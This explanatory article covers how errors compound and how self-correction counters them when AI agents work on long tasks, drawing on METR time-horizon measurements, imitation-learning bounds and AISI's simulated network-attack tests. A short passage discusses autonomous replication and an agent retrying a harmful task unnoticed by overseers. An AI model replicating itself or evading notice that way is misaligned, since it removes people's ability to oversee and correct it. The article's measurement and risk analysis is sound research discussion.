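# How errors compound, and how self-correction counters them, when AI agents work on long tasks

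## Long tasks, steps and failures: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, that uses tools in a loop. It reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, picks an action (such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page), and gets back the result. It repeats this until it declares the job done or runs out of budget. Agents write software, look things up and operate office programs, and they are more dependable on short jobs than on long ones, partly because errors compound. A longer job has more places to go wrong, and an early mistake can spoil the work that builds on it. Self-correction counters this, since an agent that notices a mistake can sometimes repair it.

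In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks why an agent that can complete a day's work can't complete two days' work by doing that twice. His answer is that "can" here means succeeding with some probability. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it gets both days right only 25% of the time, a rate too low to count as being able to do a two-day job.

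This calculation assumes that the chance of success on Tuesday does not depend on what happened on Monday, and that Monday's mistakes are never fixed. A human worker who finds Monday's mistake on Tuesday morning fixes it and carries on, perhaps a little late. How well the calculation applies to agents depends on how often they do the same.

### Agents, steps and three kinds of length

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" only for the part that decides what to do next. They call the software around it the harness (others say scaffold). The harness runs the loop, executes the tool calls, stores and retrieves notes, and retries what failed. The research organisation METR tests the model and scaffold together in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements it keeps up to date. Treating the two as one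 unit is more useful when the question is whether a job gets done, because a harness that retries a failed command lowers the failure rate without any change in the model. Chen and colleagues also report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

A step is one unit of the agent's work that can go right or wrong: an action, a tool call, or a turn (one round of the loop). Counting steps is the most direct way to measure a task's length, but the number of steps a task requires can differ a good deal from the number a particular agent takes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which introduces a test suite called HORIZON, defines the required number as the minimum number of effective actions an optimal agent would need. An agent that spends 50 actions failing repeatedly at one simple sub-task has not faced a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*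 (2026) gives the case of a twenty-operation job that repeated failures stretch to eighty. A plot of success against steps taken will therefore include some runs that are long because they were going badly.

Human time, the second measure, is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. METR uses it to express an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length, in human time, of tasks the agent completes with a given probability, often 50%. Human time has the advantage that it doesn't depend on which agent does the task.

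The time horizon measures task length in human working time, but people easily confuse it with the third measure, the agent's own running time. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at that success rate. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would try, look something up, and try again. So a task that takes a person a long time can take an agent few steps and little time.

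These measures all differ from the length of the model's context, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with a short context can work through a task of many steps if the harness keeps summarising what has happened, though the summaries may lose a detail that matters later.

The steps of a single long task build on one another. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. It describes a task of several hours as something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. This matters for the Monday and Tuesday puzzle because in a real two-day task, the agent starts Tuesday with the results of Monday's work. If the two days of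 work are unrelated, they are two one-day tasks, and an agent that fails one can still succeed at the other.

### How a task fails

Researchers usually score each attempt as a pass or a fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this even for tasks that were originally scored by degree. For each of these tasks, they set a threshold to represent human performance and counted any run below it as a failure. This is fair for most practical purposes, because one mistake can make otherwise correct work useless, as when a payroll program handles every employee correctly but sends the money to the wrong bank.

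Under this kind of scoring, a single error can make the whole task fail if it remains at the end and affects something the score depends on. If every part must be right for the result to be right, one wrong part is enough to make it wrong. A threshold reduces this risk somewhat, since a run can lose a few points and still pass. A pass or fail result also gives little information about the cause. When a run of two hundred steps fails, the result doesn't show whether the agent misread the instructions at the start or made a mistake on the last line. The longer the task, the more possible explanations there are for the same result.

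A success curve shows how the probability of completing a task changes with the task's length. For example, someone reciting poems from memory might get through a sonnet nine times in ten, a long ballad one time in three, and a book of Homer never. Plotting those chances against the number of lines in each poem gives that person's success curve.

The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next short stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. For a cyclist on a road with broken glass on it, the hazard rate is the chance of a puncture in the next hundred metres if the tyres have held up until now. The rate is constant if the glass is spread evenly along the road, and falls along the way if most of the glass is near the start. The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. Ord used it to propose that agents have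 something like a half-life, but later analysis has put this in doubt.

Unlike a puncture, many mistakes do no lasting damage. A recoverable error is one that later work can undo, such as a wrong figure in an unsent letter. An unrecoverable error, such as posting the letter to the wrong person, makes the task fail whatever the writer does next. Much depends on where in a task the two kinds of error occur. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything in the outside world. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The number of actions is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous that run was.

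An error is recoverable if it can be repaired, whether or not the agent repairs it. If the agent never notices the wrong figure, or notices it and makes it worse, the letter still goes out wrong and the run fails, as it would after an unrecoverable error. The outcome depends on how many harmful errors remain at the end.

### More steps, or harder steps

Agents fail at longer tasks more often because these tasks have more steps and because the steps tend to be harder. Ordinary test results don't separate the two causes.

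The tasks that Kwa and colleagues used differ in both the number and the difficulty of their steps. One, which takes a person three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors. The second task has more steps, and some of them require knowledge and ideas that the first doesn't, so it isn't equivalent to any number of shell-script questions.

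The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of task can have the same pass rate. For example, one task might have 70 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a slip that is fatal if left uncorrected. Another might have one hard step that the agent gets right half the time, with the rest trivial. The agent would complete each task about half the time. On the first, checking its work and undoing slips could bring the failure rate close to zero. On the second, checking helps only if the agent can recognise that its attempt is wrong and has another approach to try.

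Experimenters can separate the effect of a task's length from that of its difficulty by repeating the same kind of step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does this with a deliberately repetitive exercise in which the model looks up some values and combines them each turn. Because every turn asks for the same kind of work, a decline over the turns cannot come from the steps getting intrinsically harder. In the same study, varying how much the model had to do in each turn could significantly change how many turns different models lasted. Length and difficulty therefore both matter, and a figure for how many steps a model can manage means little without a description of the step.

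Outside such exercises, it is hard to lengthen a task without also changing its difficulty. HORIZON extends tasks by inserting sub-tasks that cannot be skipped. When *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* joins two object-handling tasks into one, the combined task may need a new kind of step, such as checking whether the agent accidentally displaced a cylinder while stacking cubes.

Evidence from more realistic work suggests that step counts alone explain little. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark built on real software tools, sorted its tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns that models spent on them. The middle and longest groups did not differ significantly in difficulty, and two of the strongest models of the time, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5, scored higher on the longest group. The paper suggests that models may often stop too early, before looking at enough of the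 available information. If so, the comparison is weaker, because the number of turns a model takes is a poor measure of how many the task requires.

METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for its GPT-5 agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run of every task, only about 3% of tasks would come out all passes or all failures over six runs, the number METR currently uses per task. So much of this agent's failure around the horizon came from particular tasks it could not do, rather than from bad luck spread evenly over the steps. These results don't show why it could not do those tasks. A task might contain one very hard step, or something that misleads the agent at the same point on every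 run.

### Compounding errors before AI agents

Researchers worried about compounding errors before language-model agents existed. They described the problem mathematically in work on imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. For example, a program can be trained on recordings of a good driver to predict, from each view of the road, how the driver steered. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, identified a flaw in treating this as ordinary prediction. The program's actions determine what it sees next. Once it drifts towards the edge of the road, it sees views that are rare in the recordings, so it makes more mistakes and drifts further.

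*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the result as a bound. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert gets into, let the task last T steps, and let the penalty at each step be at most 1. Then the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the learner has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path at each of the T steps, and once it has left, it may incur the full penalty at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the number of steps, the chance of leaving and the maximum penalty afterwards gives T × ε × T, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra penalty.

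The bound is tight, meaning that some problems do behave this way. In one example the paper cites, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. It always receives the correct previous item in training, but receives its own last output in use. With an error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes over 10 items and about 1.9 over 20, nearly four times as many. If the program always received the correct previous item, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. The growth is quadratic only while errors are still few, since T steps can contain at most T mistakes.

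The T²ε bound covers the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from its first mistake. The same paper gives another bound for when recovery is possible. Suppose an expert who took over right after a mistake would end up at most u worse off than if the mistake had not happened. Then the learner does at most uTε worse than the expert over the whole task, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task. To lower ε, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a training method that lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. Recovery here therefore requires both a task in which mistakes can be corrected and a learner trained on the situations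 its own mistakes lead to.

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, raised a similar worry about language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called such models "doomed". He argued that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He held that only a major redesign could fix this.

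Ross and Bagnell measured the expected cost of mistakes, whereas LeCun's formula gives the chance of making no fatal mistake, which requires every step to succeed, as in pass/fail scoring. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and they are never corrected. Under these assumptions, a 1% error rate reduces the chance of a correct answer to one half after about 70 tokens, and a 0.1% rate does so after about 700. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". When Fridman asked whether the truth might exert a kind of gravitational pull on the model, LeCun said no. He argued that training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and that outside that fraction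 nothing keeps the model's answers sensible.

The weak point is the meaning of e. If a model writes a wrong line in a proof, notices, crosses it out and finishes correctly, the wrong line did not take the answer outside the set of correct answers. So e has to be the rate of errors the model never repairs, which may be far lower than the rate of visible errors. Some agent benchmarks now involve runs of more than 20 million tokens. For a run of that length to have even a 50% chance of containing no fatal error, e could be no higher than about 3.5 per hundred million tokens. If agents complete such runs, nearly all of their errors must be harmless or repairable.

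Miranda proposes to replace the assumption that an agent never recovers from an error with a model of two states, on course and off course, in which an agent that is off course has a chance of getting back at every step. In his account, a strict checker, such as the software that verifies formal mathematical proofs, makes recovery possible because it rejects a bad step and the agent can then go back and try again. He presents this as a hypothesis to test, and his post reports no measurements.

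## How small gains per step become large gains on long tasks

In Miranda's two-state model, an agent can recover from a mistake. If it can't recover, LeCun's formula for tokens also applies to steps. An agent that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

The formula also works backwards. To find how long a task the agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(s). The step horizon is therefore

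H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* presents this as its first proposition. For an agent that is right on 99% of steps, the 50% step horizon is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. The horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, to 22 steps at 80%, 10 at 90%, and one at 99%.

| Per-step accuracy | 50% step horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 0.003% |
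| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above it, and about ten times the horizon. This is because, when errors are rare, ln(p) is very close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate. Halving a small error rate therefore doubles the horizon.

A one-point gain in per-step accuracy adds many more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 91% lengthens the 50% horizon by less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% lengthens it from 34 steps to 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* derives the general rule that the steps gained from a small fixed rise in accuracy grow with the inverse square of the error rate.

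### Halving the error rate on a fixed task

On a task of fixed length, halving a small per-step error rate raises the chance of success from pⁿ to about the square root of pⁿ. Two steps at the new error rate carry about as much risk as one step did at the old rate, so the whole task is now about as risky as a task half as long used to be. An agent that completes a task 10% of the time would complete it about 32% of the time after one halving, 56% after two and 75% after three.

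The early halvings are easy to miss. If an agent succeeds 0.01% of the time, the first halving raises that to 1%, a hundredfold improvement, but someone who runs the agent twenty times will most likely see only failures both before and after.

Success on a long task rises steeply as the error rate per step falls, but there is no error rate at which the task suddenly becomes possible. Going from 10% success to 90% requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 22, or between four and five halvings, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand. If the error rate halved every six months, this would take a little over two years for either task, though it would start later for the longer one. The rise looks more abrupt for the longer task only on a plot of success against accuracy per step, where the increase from 10% to 90% happens between 99.977% and 99.999% accuracy.

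### Why flat scores can hide a growing horizon

On many question-answering tests, the strongest models already score above 80%, and each new model raises the score by less than the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that the step horizon can still grow exponentially while these scores level off.

An agent's 50% horizon can keep doubling at regular intervals while its per-step accuracy rises by less and less each time. A horizon of H steps requires a per-step accuracy of 0.5 raised to the power 1/H, which is 50% for one step, 71% for two, 84% for four and 92% for eight. Doubling the horizon from 64 steps to 128 requires raising accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, and doubling it from 1,024 to 2,048 requires a gain of about three hundredths of a percentage point.

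A test of 1,000 one-step questions could barely detect the later doublings. An agent with 99.9% accuracy gets about one question wrong per test, and an agent with 99.95% accuracy gets about one wrong every two tests, even though its 50% horizon is twice as long (1,386 steps instead of 693). One mistake in the answer key would be enough to obscure the difference in their scores.

The paper concludes that short tests understate the benefit of further investment if an agent's value depends on how long a job it can complete, just as employers often pay people for their time. This is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't show that the horizon will keep growing. Each doubling requires halving the error rate again, and the formula doesn't show how much investment that takes. The error rate may also have a floor. If one step in a thousand is impossible for any agent, perhaps because a website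 is down or an instruction is ambiguous, the 50% horizon can't pass 693 steps however good the agent becomes at everything else.

The paper adopts the assumptions of constant accuracy and no self-correction only for illustration, and its own experiments contradict the first.

### The debate about emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about the same multiplication when studying how abilities change with model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on such an ability stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb. This worried AI safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

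Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attribute the suddenness to the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets a five-token answer completely right with probability p⁵. A model with 50% accuracy per token is right 3% of the time, one with 80% is right 33% of the time, and one with 95% is right 77% of the time. By contrast, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

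They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, the largest 500 times the size of the smallest, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answers had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to make the answer correct, and the improvement became smooth. When they tested many more problems, even the smallest models got some exactly right, more often than by chance, so part of the reason their accuracy had looked like zero was that too few problems had been tested. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, much as pⁿ predicts, although the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that errors in different tokens are not independent.

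Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate their argument with a scaling law in which a model's loss per token falls as a power of its size. The loss here is −ln(p), where p is the chance of the right token, so the 50% horizon in tokens is 0.693 divided by the loss. The horizon therefore grows as a power of model size. If developers multiply the size of their models by the same factor each year, the horizon grows exponentially while accuracy per token flattens out. This is one way the steady halvings could come about, provided the law continues to hold and the loss doesn't reach a floor.

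Those who replied mostly accept the multiplication but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, argues that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises a similar objection to edit distance. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is off by only one token but by 7,000 in value.

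A smooth score can also improve when the ability doesn't. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The Brier score penalises the distance between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always gives the first option 100% averages 1.5 if the right answers are evenly distributed. A model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model has learned anything about which answer goes with which question.

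Wei adds that some tasks still show a sharp rise when the scoring gives partial credit, and that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match results. The prediction problem matters more for forecasting than the shape of the curve, because knowing that the underlying progress is smooth is of limited help to someone who can't work out when the pass rate will rise sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

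For long tasks, I think the most useful reply comes from *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. It compares a model to an athlete in training, whose jump height increases gradually while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. If the athlete has to clear the hurdle, the chance of clearing it matters more than the height of the jump. Many real tasks require a series of sub-tasks to go right, so the sharp rise describes something real about them, whatever the researcher chooses to measure. The post also notes that people often can't break a task down until they have solved it. In those cases, even an exact forecast of a model's average error would not be enough to predict which tasks it will be able to do.

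### A network test with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a task called The Last Ones that allows a rough check of the formula. It is a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI records how many steps each attempt completes and whether it reaches the end.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole task. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Opus 4.6 completed nearly three quarters as many steps on average as Mythos Preview, but a pass/fail score would give it zero, the same as a model that completed no steps.

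If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a completion rate of 30% would imply a per-step accuracy of 96.3% (0.3 raised to the power 1/32). An agent with that accuracy would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure, four fewer than the 22 AISI observed. Averaging 22 steps would require an accuracy of about 97.6%, which would give a completion rate of 46%.

Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from these gaps. Under the formula, single attempts vary so widely that an average over ten could easily be off by four steps. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%, and so with a per-step accuracy from 92% to 99%. For another model, GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported 2 completions in 10, and AISI later reported 3 in 10. The results for Opus 4.6 fit the formula a little less well. For an average of 16 steps, the formula predicts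 about two completions in ten attempts, with roughly a 9% chance of none.

More data would reduce the noise, but it would not justify the assumption that the steps are equally hard. Suppose an agent always passes 31 of the steps and passes the remaining one 30% of the time. It would also finish three attempts in ten. If the hard step were the nineteenth, the agent would average 18 + 0.3 × 14, or about 22 steps, which is closer to what AISI observed than the 18 expected if the steps were equally hard. No step would then have a success rate of 96.3%, and using that figure to predict the effect of improvements would be misleading. Halving the error rate on every step raises the completion rate from 30% to 55% if the steps are equally hard, but this agent would finish more often only if it got better at the one hard step.

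A later result is consistent with both pictures. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps are equal, the error rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. If there is one hard step, the chance of passing it doubled. Telling these apart would require knowing where each attempt stopped. Failures clustered at one step would point to a barrier, while failures spread across many steps would point to ordinary slips. On Cooling Tower, AISI's other network test, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in one part of the task, which is some sign of a barrier. The newer checkpoint finished that test in 3 of 10 attempts.

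The steps of such a test also differ from the steps in the formula. Each one is a stage that may take many actions, and the attempt can continue after an action fails. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that models kept getting further as they used more. The 96.3% is therefore at best the chance of eventually getting past a stage, including retries. The test also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a defended network, models might be unable to recover from some of the same mistakes.

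AISI has since built harder tests. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models finished the hardest one in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended.

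If every step is equally likely to fail and failures are independent, a change this large requires a much lower error rate per step. Going from a true success rate of 10% to 80%, for example, takes a tenfold cut. The error rate could have fallen that much between the two generations. But if a single obstacle stopped the older model and not the newer ones, the same result would require much less improvement on the other steps.

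### Abilities that need many stages

The same arithmetic applies to some abilities that AI risk researchers watch for, because each requires several stages to all succeed. One is autonomous replication, in which an AI system would set up and maintain working copies of itself without human help. Another is independent research, which involves choosing a question, designing and carrying out the work, and drawing a sound conclusion.

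If an agent completes each of ten stages 80% of the time, it completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 90% per stage it completes the task 35% of the time, at 95% it does so 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Someone who tests each stage will see gradual improvement, while someone who tests only the whole task will see an agent that nearly always fails and then one that usually succeeds. Tests of single stages therefore give an earlier warning, though multiplying their results gives only a rough estimate of success on the whole task. The estimate can be too high because each stage starts from a clean position when tested separately, whereas in the full task the agent starts from its own earlier work, including any mistakes. It can also be too low. If an agent passes each of two stages half the time, and always in the same runs, it completes both 50% of the time, but multiplying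 gives 25%.

The forecast is even harder when some stages are less reliable than others. If an agent does nine stages with 98% reliability and can't do the tenth, it never completes the task. If a new model completes the tenth stage 90% of the time, the success rate jumps from zero to 75%. Developers who test the weakest stage will see this change coming if each stage improves smoothly. But if one stage can improve suddenly, as Wei thinks some abilities do, so can the success rate on the whole task.

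The reliability an agent needs before such an ability matters also depends on the consequences of failure. A laboratory relying on an agent's research may need it to be right nearly every time, or an easy way to spot the good results. For a harmful ability, a low success rate may be enough if the agent can try again unnoticed. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts, even if its 50% horizon is far shorter than the task.

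## Measuring task length in human time and fitting the trend

A step horizon means little unless the steps are comparable, and the 32 stages of AISI's network test may not have been. METR avoids this problem by measuring whole tasks by how long they take humans.

METR fits a curve to each model's results to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and uses that curve to find the model's time horizon. It then fits a line to the horizons of different models by release date, which gives the doubling time. Discussions of "the METR graph" often treat the two fits as one, though they can go wrong in different ways.

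### From human attempts to a success curve

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. The HCAST collection supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, because the oldest models could do almost nothing longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds.

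METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

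Each agent attempted every task about eight times in the original study, and the number is now six. The pass mark for an HCAST task is the human testers' target, and for a RE-Bench task it is the average score people reached in about eight hours. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so ten variants of one puzzle count for about as much as three unrelated tasks.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%, to the agent's results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

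p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

T50 is the 50% time horizon. When t equals T50, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 and the formula gives one half. The slope, β, sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal (T50 / t)^β. Doubling the length of a task therefore halves the odds if β is 1 and cuts them to a quarter if β is 2.

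The first version of METR's paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes (also reported in Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial*, 2025) and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (59 / 15)^β must equal 4, which makes β about 1.01. The curve then predicts the success rate for a task of any other length. For a four-hour task, the predicted odds are (59 / 240)^1.01, or about 0.24 to 1, which is a success rate of 19%.

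If each 59-minute stretch of work had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would complete about 6% of four-hour tasks, because four hours is roughly four such stretches. METR's curve gives a much higher success rate at that length, and survival models of the same data explain the curve's shape differently.

METR uses the logarithm of human time because its tasks range from seconds to many hours. On this scale, 3 minutes is as far from 30 minutes as 30 minutes is from 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal distances on this scale are equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. He refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a flexible curve, which doesn't assume in advance how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose close to linearly elsewhere on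 the scale. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with far less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To fit the trend across models, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and draws a straight line. A straight line here means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The estimate was 212 days in the first version of the paper, in March 2025. In a later version, which included OpenAI's o3, it was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240.

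METR (2026) released a revised measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, in January of that year. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 that were faulty or confusing, changed 53, and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
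| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure did not change, partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The recent trend got steeper because the new tasks lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones'. The first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon therefore doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

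The 89-day estimate is less reliable than the 196-day one. It comes from about two years of releases, METR gave no confidence interval for it, and it depends on the choice of tasks. Fithian's result is another reason for caution, because models crossed most of the range where extra minutes add little difficulty during the period when the trend seems to speed up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, released in December 2024, had one of about 40. This may explain some of the acceleration, but it can't explain the growth from 40 minutes to several hours.

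Based on the revised figures, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about ten times a year, compared with about three times a year before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling about every 110 days. The post links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizable share of the computing budget.

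Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. METR's paper extrapolated to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. A model with a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 is 3.8 doublings short of that. At 196 days per doubling, models would reach 167 hours in February 2028, and at 89 days, in January 2027.

### The March 2026 correction and the latest readings

The 12-hour model is Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated its horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, then found a mistake in the regularization it used to fit the curve and logged a correction on 3 March 2026. Regularization adds a penalty to the fit, here on the slope β, to keep a few results from producing an extreme curve.

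A penalty that is too strong makes the curve too flat, which inflates the horizon for a capable model. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, and there are few longer tasks to show where it starts to fail. If β is 1, the curve falls to 50% at four hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.8, the curve falls to 50% at 5.7 hours. This affects weaker models less, because they have plenty of results on both sides of their 50% point.

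The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of one doubling. This is too little to change the general picture, but the January doubling times predate the correction and are probably slightly too short.

The sampling error is far larger. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to estimate its 50% point, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. It was clearly better than earlier models, but it was unclear from the results by how much. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months might have been a statistical artefact.

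METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the revised suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's next large update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the first suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but results are weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations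 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Horizons at 80% and 99%

An employer who needs a job done can rarely accept a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons and doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate.

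The fraction seems to have shrunk since. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was four times its 80% horizon. When METR first measured Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes, a factor of 14, which implies a β of about 0.53. The fitting mistake probably accounts for part of this, since a curve that is too flat puts its 80% and 50% points too far apart. Differences between tasks could account for the rest. A model that completes some day-long tasks nearly every time but fails certain half-hour tasks nearly every time has a flat curve, even if chance has little effect on any single run.

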